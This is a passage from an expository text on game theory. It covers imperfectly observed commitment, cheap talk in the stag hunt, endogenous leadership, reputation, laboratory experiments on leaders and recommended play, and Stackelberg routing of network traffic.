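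The argument works for any error rate above zero, as long as every move can produce every signal and the follower has a single best reply to each move. In a pure equilibrium the follower already knows what the leader will do, so the signal doesn't affect her reply. The leader can't influence that reply, so he must play a best reply to it. The pure equilibrium outcomes are therefore exactly those of the simultaneous game, and Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first-mover advantage.

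In the stag hunt, this brings back (Hare, Hare) as an equilibrium outcome. Suppose fog makes Calliope mistake Artemis's path 1 per cent of the time, and Calliope is sure that Artemis will hunt hares. If Calliope sees Artemis on the stag path, she assumes the fog misled her and hunts hares anyway. Artemis would have to hunt the stag alone, so she hunts hares too. Subgame perfection no longer rules out Calliope's vow to hunt hares whatever Artemis does, because in the fog Calliope can never be certain that Artemis has gone for the stag.

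(Stag, Stag) also survives, because it is an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. So Artemis can still get 9 in a pure equilibrium, whereas Bagwell's leader can't get 5. But she can no longer enforce that outcome.

If Calliope's glimpse of Artemis is reliable, the bad equilibrium requires her to be very sure beforehand that Artemis is not hunting stag. Calliope hunts stag if the odds that Artemis is doing so are at least 7 to 1. Seeing Artemis hunt stag, with a glimpse that is right 99 per cent of the time, multiplies the odds by 99, so initial odds of 7 to 99, or a probability of 6.6 per cent, are enough. If the fog misleads her 10 per cent of the time, she needs to start at 44 per cent, and if it misleads her one time in a thousand, at 0.7 per cent. Whether the bad equilibrium survives therefore depends on how large the error rate is compared with the probability the follower initially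 gives to the leader hunting stag.

This also means an error-prone leader can be easier to believe. Suppose the leader in Bagwell's game makes the wrong move by mistake 2 per cent of the time, and the signal is still wrong 1 per cent of the time. If he aims for C, an S signal is about twice as likely to come from a real S as from a misreading, so the follower replies with S. The leader therefore does better to aim for S, and the follower still believes whichever signal she gets. The only pure equilibrium is now close to the Stackelberg outcome, and the leader's expected payoff is about 4.96.

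### Mixed equilibria and the cost of looking

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed equilibria, and that nobody had justified ignoring them. With 1 per cent noise, Bagwell's game has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. The follower answers an S signal with S. A C signal is equally likely to come from a real C or an error, so she is indifferent between S and C, and plays S 49 per cent of the time and C 51 per cent.

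If the leader switches from S to C, he gains 1 directly. But the chance that the follower plays S falls from about 99.5 to 49.5 per cent, and since her S is worth 2 more to him than her C, he loses 1. The gain and loss cancel, so he is willing to mix, and his expected payoff is 4.99. Van Damme and Hurkens show that the game always has an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. Turocy finds that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time.

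The game has a third equilibrium, in which the leader plays S only 1 per cent of the time and expects 4.01. The noise therefore turns a game with one sensible outcome into one with three equilibria. Van Damme and Hurkens combine Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection with Harsanyi's later one, and the combination selects the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. Huck and Müller's subjects also moved towards that outcome as they gained experience. The selected equilibrium has the usual weakness of mixed equilibria, though, because the leader is indifferent between S and C and has no particular reason to play C exactly as often as the signal is wrong.

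*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) finds that, with more players, a particular pure subgame perfect equilibrium may not survive slight noise in how commitments are observed. In generic games, however, at least one subgame perfect outcome remains close to an equilibrium of the noisy game.

A follower may also have to pay to see the leader's move. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games even a small cost of looking gives the players the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't see the leader's move. In the duopoly where the price is 12 minus total output, the leader has a single best output for any probability that the follower looks. The follower can predict this output without looking, so it won't pay to confirm it. The leader then gains nothing by producing more than 4 units,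 and both firms earn 16.

Bagwell's game avoids this problem because its leader can be indifferent between two moves. If looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time and gets exactly 5, while the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S without looking. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) similarly finds that contests, where rivals spend effort to win a prize, have a mixed equilibrium that preserves the whole value of commitment when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy. Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational.

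### Going back on the move

A leader most needs its move to be irreversible when it aims for an outcome that is not an equilibrium, since only then is it tempted to reverse the move once the follower has complied. In Bagwell's game, a leader who has committed to S and seen the follower play S would gain 1 by switching to C, so switching must carry a penalty greater than 1.

The commitment only has to block the change that tempts the leader. The duopolist who produces 6 units would like to cut back to 4.5, so promising to produce at least 6 works as well as promising exactly 6. Committing to at least 5 units still helps. The follower then produces 3.5, and the leader would like to cut back to 4.25 but can't. The leader earns 17.5, compared with 16 without commitment and 18 with full commitment. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier prove in *The Limits of Commitment* that the leader's payoff always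 falls between these two benchmarks when its options are divided into separate ranges and it can commit only to one of the ranges.

Artemis doesn't want to turn back once Calliope has joined her, but it still matters whether she could. If she can turn back freely and unseen, Calliope learns no more from her setting off for the stag than from a promise, and the game is the same as the original stag hunt. Suppose instead that Artemis loses k points if she turns back. If k is above 7, she will hunt the stag even if she expects Calliope to hunt hares, so Calliope can be sure that she will.

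If k is between 1 and 7, Calliope has to think about why Artemis set off for the stag. Artemis could have had 7 by going straight for hares. Setting off for the stag and then turning back gives her at most 8 − k, which is less than 7, so the trip makes sense only if she means to keep hunting it. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. A partly reversible move can persuade Calliope, but only if she reasons this way.

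### Promises instead of moves

The same odds show why Aumann thought a promise to hunt stag was worthless. Artemis would make the promise whatever she intended to do, so hearing it doesn't change Calliope's odds, whereas a glimpse through light fog multiplies them by 99.

Artemis's promise to hunt the stag carries some information if she sometimes admits that she plans to hunt hares. Suppose Calliope starts at even odds that Artemis will hunt the stag, and needs odds of 7 to 1 before she will hunt it too. The promise will persuade her only if Artemis makes it no more than one time in seven when she plans to hunt hares.

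Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reports Joseph Farrell's 1988 reply that it matters whether the speaker chooses her move before or after she speaks. If Artemis has already decided to hunt hares, she has a reason to lie, and Aumann is right. If she speaks before deciding, she does best by keeping her word when she thinks Calliope is more than 7/8 likely to believe her. Charness tested both orders, and behaviour fitted Aumann's view better when the speaker chose her move first.

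A slight dislike of lying also helps. Suppose a false promise lowers Artemis's payoff by a tiny amount. If she is sure that Calliope will believe her, keeping her word gives her 9 and breaking it gives her just under 8. If she is sure that Calliope will ignore her, lying only lowers her payoff. She lies only if she is unsure whether Calliope will believe her. Charness cites a theory by Hurkens that predicts a speaker will succeed if her messages reduce her payoff, even by an arbitrarily small amount.

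Aumann's objection can apply even when there is hardly any risk. In an example that Charness takes from Andreas Blume, a hunter who waits alone for the stag gets 6.9 instead of 0, and the other payoffs stay the same. Artemis's promise still carries no information, but Calliope should now hunt the stag if she thinks there is more than a 1/11 chance that Artemis will, and (Stag, Stag) is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Blume found that one-sided talk can reliably bring about the speaker's preferred equilibrium if the other equilibrium does not risk-dominate it.

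### Who moves first

If leading is an advantage, both players may try to lead. In 1990 the economists Hamilton and Slutsky proposed a game in which the players' own choices determine the order of play. Each player acts in one of two periods. A player who waits sees whether the other has acted and, if so, what they chose. If both wait, they choose simultaneously in the second period.

In the duopoly, suppose each firm either commits early to the leader's 6 units or waits.

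| | Firm 2 commits | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 commits** | 0, 0 | 18, 9 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

If both firms commit, together they produce 12 units and the price falls to 0. In each of the two pure equilibria, one firm leads and the other waits. Hamilton and Slutsky argued that one of these equilibria would occur but could not say which.

*Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) uses risk dominance to choose between the equilibrium in which Firm 1 leads and the one in which Firm 2 leads. The two tie if the firms are identical. If each unit costs Firm 1 a point to produce and costs Firm 2 nothing, the recomputed table gives a product of the firms' losses from switching alone of 17.75 when Firm 2 leads and 12.5 when Firm 1 leads, so risk dominance selects Firm 2, the low-cost firm, as leader. Firm 2 is willing to commit if it is 79 per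 cent sure that Firm 1 will wait, while Firm 1 needs to be 84 per cent sure that Firm 2 will wait.

That table allows each firm only two strategies, but in the full game a firm can commit to any output. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore had to use Harsanyi and Selten's general definition of risk dominance, which traces how players' expectations move from initial uncertainty towards an equilibrium. That definition gave the same answer.

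The follower sometimes does better than the leader. Suppose two firms sell similar products and have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 12 minus twice its own price plus the other's price. If they set prices simultaneously, each charges 4 and earns 32. If one sets its price first, it charges about 4.29 and earns 32.14, while the follower charges about 4.07 and earns 33.15. Both gain, but the follower gains more because it can slightly undercut the leader.

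*Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that the follower in a symmetric duopoly earns either more than the leader or less than it would under simultaneous play. The result holds when the game has a single symmetric equilibrium and a firm that always plays its best reply either always gains or always loses when the other firm raises its price or output.

To see why, take price competition, where a firm that replies optimally earns more the higher the other's price is. If the leader prices below the simultaneous price, the follower earns less than under simultaneous play. If the leader prices above it, the follower charges less than the leader. The follower then earns more than the leader, because it is replying optimally to the higher price, while the leader earns at most what an optimal reply to the lower price would earn. The same reasoning works for quantities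 with the directions reversed.

So either both firms want to lead or both want to follow. The earlier version, von Stengel (2003), suggests that this makes it hard for them to settle between themselves who moves first.

Players who agree on the best equilibrium can still end up in a worse one, even though either would make a good leader. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing*, show how this can happen in Hi-Lo. Both players may choose Low in the first period because each expects the other to. Waiting is risky because the other may wait too, and the two may then fail to match. Committing to Low at once is therefore a reasonable precaution, and the bad equilibrium survives the usual removal of dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

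The outcome is better in the stag hunt. The table gives Artemis's payoffs. A player who waits plays a best response if the other has already moved, and otherwise follows the plan in the table.

| Artemis's plan | Calliope: Stag early | Calliope: Hare early | Calliope: wait, then Stag | Calliope: wait, then Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag early** | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| **Hare early** | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
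| **Wait, then Stag** | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| **Wait, then Hare** | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

For both Artemis and Calliope, waiting and then hunting hares is never worse than hunting hares early, and it is sometimes better. If both rule out leaving early for hares, leaving early for the stag gives each of them 9 whatever the other does. A hare hunter has no reason to rush because the other's choice never hurts her, whereas a player who has chosen Low gets nothing if the other chooses High. The hunters must see each other clearly, and each must trust the other not to leave early for hares.

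Van Damme and Hurkens show that in games where both players rank one pure equilibrium above every other outcome, stronger solution concepts also select that equilibrium. One such concept is based on the smallest sets of strategies that contain all the best replies to one another.

When players disagree about the best outcome, the number of chances to commit can decide who leads. The following example is from van Damme and Hurkens, with a number filled in.

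| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

With simultaneous moves, the row player chooses B and the column player chooses R, for payoffs of 1 and 2, respectively. If they have one early chance to commit, the row player commits to T and the payoffs are 2 and 1. If they have two early chances, the column player anticipates this and commits to R at the first, which restores the payoffs of 1 and 2. With three, the row player commits first, and the predicted outcome keeps alternating with each additional chance.

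### Reputation as a commitment

A patient player who faces many opponents in turn can do almost as well as a leader, even if it cannot commit. Suppose the firm from the service game meets a new customer every day. The firm and the customer choose simultaneously, and later customers see what the firm did. Committing to good service would give the firm 2 a day, compared with 1 in the only equilibrium of the one-day game.

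Repetition alone doesn't solve the problem. Manea's *Reputation* describes Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin's result that a patient player's repeated game has a wide range of equilibrium payoffs if everyone knows exactly what the player wants. In one equilibrium, the firm provides poor service every day and nobody ever buys.

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989), customers think there is some chance, perhaps 1 per cent, that the firm is of a kind that always provides good service. An ordinary firm can imitate this kind, and the question is how long customers can go on expecting bad service from it.

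A customer stays away only if she thinks good service is at most 50 per cent likely. The committed kind of firm is certain to provide good service, so if the firm does provide it, the probability that it is the committed kind at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. On other days, good service never lowers that probability. If it starts at 1 per cent, six doublings raise it to 64 per cent, and at that point customers buy. A firm that always provides good service therefore loses at most six customers in this way, in any equilibrium.

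Suppose the firm values each day's payoff at δ times the previous day's, where the discount factor δ is slightly below 1. In the worst case, the six days without customers all come at the start, so imitation gives the firm an average of at least 2δ⁶ per day, or 1.88 at δ = 0.99. The firm must get at least this much in any Nash equilibrium, since it could always imitate. This bound approaches 2 as δ approaches 1, and it rules out the equilibrium in which nobody ever buys. Even if customers think there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the firm is committed, a firm that imitates loses at most 19 customers.

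In the stag hunt the same process is slower. If Artemis meets a new partner every day, each partner will hunt stag only if at least 7/8 sure that she will too, so a day of hunting stag alone raises partners' probability that she always hunts stag by a factor of only 8/7. If that probability starts at 1 per cent, she may go hungry for up to 34 days. The lower bound on her average payoff is then about 6.4 a day at δ = 0.99, which is less than the 7 she can get from hares, and 8.7 at δ = 0.999. The leader needs more patience to establish an equilibrium by reputation when the follower's part in it is riskier.

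Levine and Fudenberg's bound concerns a player who would like to commit to a pure strategy, so it guarantees the firm 2 rather than the 2.5 that a mixed commitment could bring. Manea's definition of the payoff also follows the pessimistic rule. The argument requires opponents who respond to what they expect today, so they must be short-lived or very impatient. An opponent who also cared about the future might refuse to buy for a long time in the hope of better terms.

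The opponents must also be able to see what the patient player did. Levine and Fudenberg note that this condition needs care when the two sides don't move simultaneously. Suppose the customer decides first and learns about the service only if she buys. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is committed, she stays away. Nobody then finds out what the service is like, so the next customer has no more reason to buy than she did. The firm never gets the chance to build a reputation, however patient it is.

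## Experiments with leaders and recommended equilibria

The followers in the previous sections cared only about their own payoffs and mostly reasoned correctly about each other. Participants in laboratory experiments earn money according to the payoff table, but some resent an unequal split, some doubt the rest of their group, and some ignore the leader.

### Moving first

Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann ran an experiment on Stackelberg's duopoly with paid subjects. Followers often punished leaders who tried to exploit the first move. Given how followers actually responded, leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the Stackelberg quantity.

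Punishment is tempting in the duopoly where the price is 12 minus total output. A leader who produces 6 units earns 18 and leaves the follower with 9. If the follower replies with 4 units instead of 3, the price falls to 2, and the leader earns 12 and the follower 8. The follower gives up 1 to reduce the leader's profit by 6. A leader who produces 5 units earns only 0.5 less and leaves the follower with 12.25, so the follower has less to resent.

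The same problem can arise when a leader enforces an equilibrium of the original game, because the follower's loss from refusing may be small enough to accept. In the earlier game, when the leader commits to T, the leader gets 3 and the follower gets 1, although the follower would have gotten 6 in the other equilibrium. If the follower refuses, it loses 1 and the leader loses 3. Calliope also loses only 1 if she leaves Artemis alone with the stag, but she has no grievance, because complying gives each of them 9. A leader can therefore probably count on more obedience when it enforces an equilibrium that both players prefer.

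With several followers, the main obstacle is each follower's doubt that the others will follow. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, had 252 subjects play a minimum-effort game in groups of four. Each player chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned 200 points, plus 6 times the group's lowest effort, minus 5 times their own. Each player earns 240 if everyone chooses 40 and 200 if everyone chooses 0, but a player who chooses 40 while another chooses 0 earns nothing.

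In some groups, a randomly chosen leader picked an effort first, and the others saw it before choosing. In others, the leader only suggested a number, and then all four chose at the same time. Some groups had a leader for the first ten rounds, and others got one only after playing ten rounds without a leader.

After ten rounds without a leader, the lowest effort was 0 in 32 of 35 groups. Most of these groups then got a leader. Average effort rose for a round or two, but every group that had been at 0 was back at 0 ten rounds later. Groups that had a leader from the start did better. After ten rounds, the lowest effort was above 0 in 5 of the 14 groups whose leader moved first, and in 4 of the 14 whose leader made suggestions. When the experimenters removed the leaders, the number with a lowest effort above 0 fell from nine to six in one round and to five by the end.

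Moving first was thus hardly better than making a suggestion, and the payoffs help explain why. Raising your effort from 0 to 10 costs 50 points and earns 60 if everyone else does the same, so you need to be five-sixths sure that they will. With three others acting independently, you need to be 94 per cent sure of each one. A follower who has seen the leader choose 10 has only two others to worry about, but still needs to be 91 per cent sure of each. Like Artemis with two followers, the leader has made high effort a possible equilibrium among the followers but has not removed the bad one. In theory, high effort would be the only outcome if all four players chose in turn and saw every earlier choice. The last player would do best to match the lowest effort so far, the third player could count on that, and so on back to the first, who would choose 40.

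Dong and colleagues also asked each follower to state in advance how they would reply to every effort the leader might choose or suggest. Most followers either matched the leader or chose 0 whatever the leader did. In groups that played ten rounds without a leader and then got one who suggested an effort, about 30 per cent of followers at first planned to choose 0 even if the leader suggested 40. Ten rounds later, about 75 per cent did. With three followers in a group, the chance that none of them plans to choose 0 is about one in three at the first rate and less than one in fifty at the second.

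Some leaders made matters worse by not following their own suggestions. In the first round, 6 of the 14 leaders who made a suggestion chose a different effort from the one they had suggested. Their suggestions averaged 30 but their efforts averaged only 21, and most followers had believed them. Using the followers' stated replies, Dong and colleagues calculate that leaders would not have earned more by choosing a higher effort. Over the whole experiment, players earned less on average than the 200 points that anyone could secure by choosing an effort of 0.

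These payoffs are unusually harsh. Cartwright and colleagues (2013) used a more forgiving version of the game and found that leading by example raised effort in many groups, though few reached the maximum. Sahin and colleagues (2015) found that leading by example and making suggestions raised effort by similar amounts.

### One speaker or two

In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) had pairs of subjects play a stag hunt. A player who hunts hare gets 800 points whatever the other does, and two players who both hunt stag get 1,000 each. They compared play without messages, with a message from one player, and with simultaneous messages from both. The table shows their results alongside those of two other experiments. The second column gives how sure a player must be that the other will hunt stag before hunting stag is worthwhile, and the last three give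 the percentage of pairs in which both hunted stag.

| Experiment | Confidence needed | No messages | One speaker | Two speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 80% | 0 | 53 | 90 |
| Clark and colleagues, same game | 80% | 2 | not tested | 70 |
| Clark and colleagues, game like Aumann's | 87.5% | 5.5 | not tested | 18.5 |
| Charness, Aumann's game | 87.5% | 17 | 86 | not tested |

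Messages helped in every case. In Cooper's game, players did better when both could send messages than when only one could, perhaps because a lone sender gets no reply and has to guess whether the other player was convinced.

The last two rows are harder to reconcile. Aumann's objection to promises applies to both games, yet with messages 86 per cent of Charness's pairs reached the stag outcome and only 18.5 per cent of Clark's did. Having fewer speakers can't be the general explanation, because it made things worse in Cooper's game. The subjects may have differed in how much they trusted each other to begin with, and people already inclined to choose Stag need less persuading. Charness's subjects, students in Barcelona, chose Stag 29 per cent of the time in this game without messages.

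Charness found messages less effective when speakers chose their action before sending them. In that order, only 46 per cent of announcements of Stag led both players to choose it, and the results were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages.

He also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same message forms, to check whether people simply like to keep their written word. Speakers announced the cooperative action 80 per cent of the time, but speakers and listeners together defected in 90 per cent of their choices. In these experiments, messages helped people reach an equilibrium but did not keep them at an outcome from which each player would rather deviate.

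In the game where one player prefers the opera and the other the fight, each wants to announce their own favourite, so simultaneous announcements are likely to clash. If only one player can speak, the message works almost like a first move, because the speaker wants to go where they said they would and the listener does best to follow. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) found that communication made equilibrium play significantly more frequent, and that one-way messages worked better than two-way ones.

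Messages can also help larger groups. In a minimum-effort game, Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann found that efficiency rose significantly when every player announced an intended effort. Later experiments found that the gain depends on how clear the messages are and how much they cost to send.

### Advice from outside the game

A proposal can also come from someone who isn't playing. In *Credible assignments in coordination games*, Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) studied assignments, in which an outside party tells each player what to do but cannot enforce it. An assignment is credible if the players follow it.

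*Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* applies the idea to a stag hunt. Most subjects failed to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium without an assignment, and most reached it with one. It made no difference whether the assignment was common knowledge or only "almost" so. But in the global games described earlier, a small failure of common knowledge about the payoffs makes rational hunters give up on the stag. People told to hunt the stag seem to worry less than those hunters about what the other player thinks they believe.

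Players follow some recommended equilibria more readily than others. In *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play*, Brandts and Macleod suggested equilibria to their subjects and observed which suggestions they followed. In simple one-stage games, it mattered whether the equilibrium was perfect, meaning that each player's choice remains optimal when there is a small chance that the other makes a mistake. The equilibrium (T, l) in Game 2 is not perfect, so a follower told to play l has nothing to gain by obeying and something to lose.

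Brandts and Macleod also found that subjects' choices depended on payoffs they would receive only if someone departed from the recommendation. This fits the stag hunt, where the danger is that a hunter waits alone. In two-stage games, they found support for the view that subgame perfect equilibria are stable, which suggests that people may not follow a recommended equilibrium that rests on an empty threat like Calliope's vow.

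Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma studied why people reject advice. They recommended a correlated equilibrium to their subjects, who followed their recommendations more often when they knew they were playing against computers that always followed theirs. At least part of the subjects' reluctance therefore came from doubt that other people would follow their recommendations.

Whether players follow advice also depends on the game's other outcomes. John Duffy and Nick Feltovich found that players followed recommendations more readily when the recommendations formed a correlated equilibrium that gave both players higher payoffs than the symmetric Nash equilibrium. Bone and colleagues found that recommendations worked less well if the game had a cooperative outcome with a higher total payoff and the adviser recommended something else. An outsider who wants players to follow a recommendation should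 therefore choose an equilibrium that is good for everyone.

*Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (2005) reports an experiment in which groups of four repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a common project. The outcome in which everyone contributes equally and efficiently was difficult to assign credibly even though it is good for everyone, as one would expect when each person is tempted to let others contribute.

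Former players can give useful advice too. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher asked people who had finished a minimum-effort game to advise their successors, and paid them an amount equal to their successors' winnings. The advice improved coordination if it was good enough and everyone in the group knew that everyone else had received it.

### Managers of a firm stuck at low effort

Brandts and Cooper (2005), in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, let managers use both money and messages. Each of the 86 firms had four employees who played a minimum-effort game for up to 30 rounds. An employee earned 200 points, minus 5 times their own effort, plus a bonus rate B times the lowest effort in the firm. The manager earned 100 points plus (60 − 4B) times the lowest effort.

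The bonus rate was fixed at 6 for the first ten rounds, which gives the same payoffs as in Dong's experiment. By round 10, the lowest effort was 0 in 77 of the firms. The manager could then set any whole-number bonus rate from 6 to 15 in each round.

The manager cannot use this bonus to enforce high effort. It depends on the lowest effort in the firm, so an employee who works harder than the others loses 5 points per extra unit of effort and gains nothing, whatever the bonus rate. Everyone choosing 0 is therefore always a strict equilibrium. A higher rate reduces the confidence employees need in each other, but doesn't remove the need for it. At a rate of 6, each must be 94 per cent sure that each colleague will do the same before raising effort from 0 to 10, and at 14 they must be 71 per cent sure. A higher rate also leaves the manager with less from the same effort. If all the employees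 choose 40, the manager earns 1,540 points at a rate of 6 and only 260 at 14.

Some managers could only set the bonus. Others could also write to their employees, and in a third group of firms the employees could write back to the manager but not to each other. Average bonus rates were between 9 and 10 in all three groups. The table gives the average lowest effort, out of a possible 40, after the manager took over.

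| | Cleveland | Barcelona | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus only | 5.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Manager writes | 15.4 | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| Manager and employees write | 28.0 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

The right-hand column is slightly misleading because most firms where only the manager wrote were in Cleveland, and most with two-way messages were in Barcelona. Within each city, letting the employees reply added about 12 to the lowest effort. Messages from the manager alone added about 10 in Cleveland and hardly anything in Barcelona.

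Brandts and Cooper had research assistants classify the content of every message, then estimated how each kind affected effort, controlling for effort in the previous two rounds. Asking for high effort raised the manager's profit in that round by about 33 per cent, and pointing out that everyone would gain raised it by about 19 per cent. Drawing attention to the bonus, usually implying that it was a good one, raised profit by about 34 per cent. Raising the bonus by one point slightly reduced profit, because the extra pay cost more than the extra effort brought in. When the lowest effort in the previous round was 0, a higher bonus increased profit by about 6 per cent, still far less than the best messages did.

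These estimates are less secure than the comparison between groups of firms because managers chose their own words, and a manager who writes well may also be better in other ways. But successful and unsuccessful managers offered similar bonuses in their first five rounds, and the successful ones sent about twice as many relevant messages.

Employees' most useful messages gave the manager advice. One employee, whose manager had been setting bonuses without writing to employees, wrote "Send us some messages". The manager did so, and effort rose. Employees had good reason to advise the manager because they could not speak to each other, and only the manager could tell all four what to expect.

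Dong's leaders did not have the same success with groups that were stuck at 0. They could only suggest a number, and the bonus stayed at 6, whereas the managers could explain themselves and paid more. Higher pay alone was not enough for the managers who couldn't send messages. Neither experiment shows whether the managers' messages would have worked as well at the lowest rate of pay.

### Group size, growth and misplaced credit

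A group that does well under a leader might have done just as well without one. In *The Illusion of Leadership*, Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001) had small and large groups play a coordination game for two or three rounds. A randomly chosen subject then gave a speech urging everyone to choose the efficient action. Small groups generally coordinate well in this game and large groups badly, and the speeches did little to change this. Subjects nevertheless attributed the difference to the quality of the leaders. In a second experiment, both small and large groups coordinated efficiently, and subjects gave their second leader less credit than the first.

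The same mistake is easy to make outside the laboratory, where nobody assigns leaders at random and an easy task can make a leader look good. Brandts and Cooper avoid this mistake by comparing firms of the same size that differed in whether messages were possible.

Results from small groups may not carry over to large ones even when the experimenters take such care. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* reports an experiment with a bank-run game, in which keeping money in the bank pays best if enough others do the same. Public announcements gave the players something to coordinate on. When the better strategy was risky enough, the behaviour of groups of ten did not predict that of larger groups. Most of the groups in the experiments on leaders and messages had ten members or fewer.

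Someone who can decide how a group forms has another way to select the equilibrium. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Roberto Weber started with small groups, which coordinate easily, and added new members who knew the group's history. He found that large groups grown this way could coordinate efficiently, although groups that started large never did.

Van Huyck's minimum-effort game shows why adding players to an established group might help. Suppose 14 players have worked at the highest level for some time and are certain of each other. When a fifteenth joins, each of the 14 needs to be only 50 per cent sure of the newcomer, whereas in a new group of 15 each player would need to be 95 per cent sure of each of the others. The newcomer can also see what the others have been doing.

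A group can also grow without anyone in charge. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let groups merge and members leave in a game where larger groups could earn more. Large, efficient groups formed in most of their communities. They grew from small "seed" groups whose members worked at full effort and did not overreact when others occasionally fell short.

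How fast a group grows also matters, at least in a related game. Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, studied voluntary contributions to a public good that became more productive as the group grew. Slow growth led to more cooperation and higher earnings than fast growth, for both the original members and the newcomers.

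## A network manager who routes part of the traffic

Unlike the hunters and the employees, drivers choosing between roads usually play a game with a single equilibrium, so there is no better one to steer them to. That equilibrium can waste a lot of time, but a manager who controls some of the traffic can improve the outcome by routing that share first and letting everyone else respond.

### Pigou's two links

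The usual model has one unit of traffic and several parallel links between the same two points. A link's delay depends on its load, the amount of traffic on it. Each user controls a negligible part of the traffic and takes the quickest link, so in equilibrium all the links in use have the same delay and no unused link is quicker. The social cost is the total delay, the sum of each link's load times its delay.

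In an example named after the economist Arthur Pigou, the first link's delay equals its load, and the second link's delay is always 1. The first link is never slower than the second, so everyone takes it, and the social cost is 1. If x is the load on the first link, the social cost is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Selfish users don't split this way because each one ignores the delay they cause to others on the first link. The price of anarchy is 4/3, and Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it is never higher in networks whose delays are straight-line functions of load.

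Suppose a manager controls a share a of the traffic and sends it all over the second link. The other users take the first link, whose delay falls to 1 − a, so the social cost is a + (1 − a)². With a quarter of the traffic, the manager reduces the cost to 13/16, and with half it reaches the optimum of 3/4. A manager with more than half sends half of all the traffic over the second link and the rest of its share over the first. The manager therefore needs at least half of the traffic to enforce the optimum.

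The optimistic and pessimistic rules give the same answer here, because the users have only one equilibrium for each routing the manager chooses. The same is true of any network with negligible users. Swamy notes in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games* that any two equilibria have the same delay on every link. A manager who cares about the social cost also has no reason to regret enforcing the optimum, since no other routing could lower that cost.

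### A few large users

In 1997, Yannis Korilis, Aurel Lazar and Ariel Orda studied a manager facing a limited number of large users, each of which splits its traffic among parallel links to minimise its own total delay. In their model, a link with capacity c and load f has a delay of 1/(c − f), a standard queueing formula that grows without limit as the load approaches capacity. Once the manager fixes its routing, the users have exactly one equilibrium. Goldberg and Polpinit (2007), in *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game*, credit earlier work with proving this for any finite number of users who can split their traffic over parallel links.

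Korilis and his co-authors showed that the manager can always enforce the optimum against a single user, however little traffic the manager controls. The proof compares what the optimum requires with what the user wants:

1. At the optimum, adding a little traffic to any link in use must raise the total delay by the same amount. That amount is c/(c − f)², so the spare capacity c − f on each link must be k√c, where k is the same for all links. The optimal load is therefore c − k√c.
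2. The user counts only the delay to its own traffic. If it has load y on a link, adding a little more costs it (c − f + y)/(c − f)². When the total loads are optimal, this is the same on every link it uses if y = μc − k√c, for some number μ.
3. The user's load fits within the optimal load as long as μ is at most 1. The more traffic the user has, the higher μ is, and it reaches 1 only when the user controls all the traffic.

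The manager can therefore always fill the gap. On each link the user uses, it adds traffic of (1 − μ)c, in proportion to the link's capacity, and it sends all the traffic on the other links.

With several users, the loads they want may add up to more than the optimal load on the largest link. The manager can't remove their traffic, so it can enforce the optimum only if its own share of the total is large enough to leave them with less traffic. We can calculate this threshold for five links from *The price of Optimum in Stackelberg games* (Kaporis, Politopoulou and Spirakis, 2005). The total traffic is 1, and the selfish loads are the loads that users would choose if each controlled a negligible amount of traffic.

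| Capacity | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish load** | 0.452 | 0.252 | 0.152 | 0.092 | 0.052 |
| **Optimal load** | 0.402 | 0.238 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| **Delay at the optimal load** | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 8.7 |

If the users are all the same size, the formulas above give the smallest share of the traffic that the manager needs:

| Number of users | Total traffic 0.5 | Total traffic 1 | Total traffic 1.5 |
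|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| 3 | 41% | 32% | 7% |
| 5 | 46% | 48% | 14% |
| 10 | 46% | 60% | 32% |
| Infinitely many | 46% | 60% | 64% |

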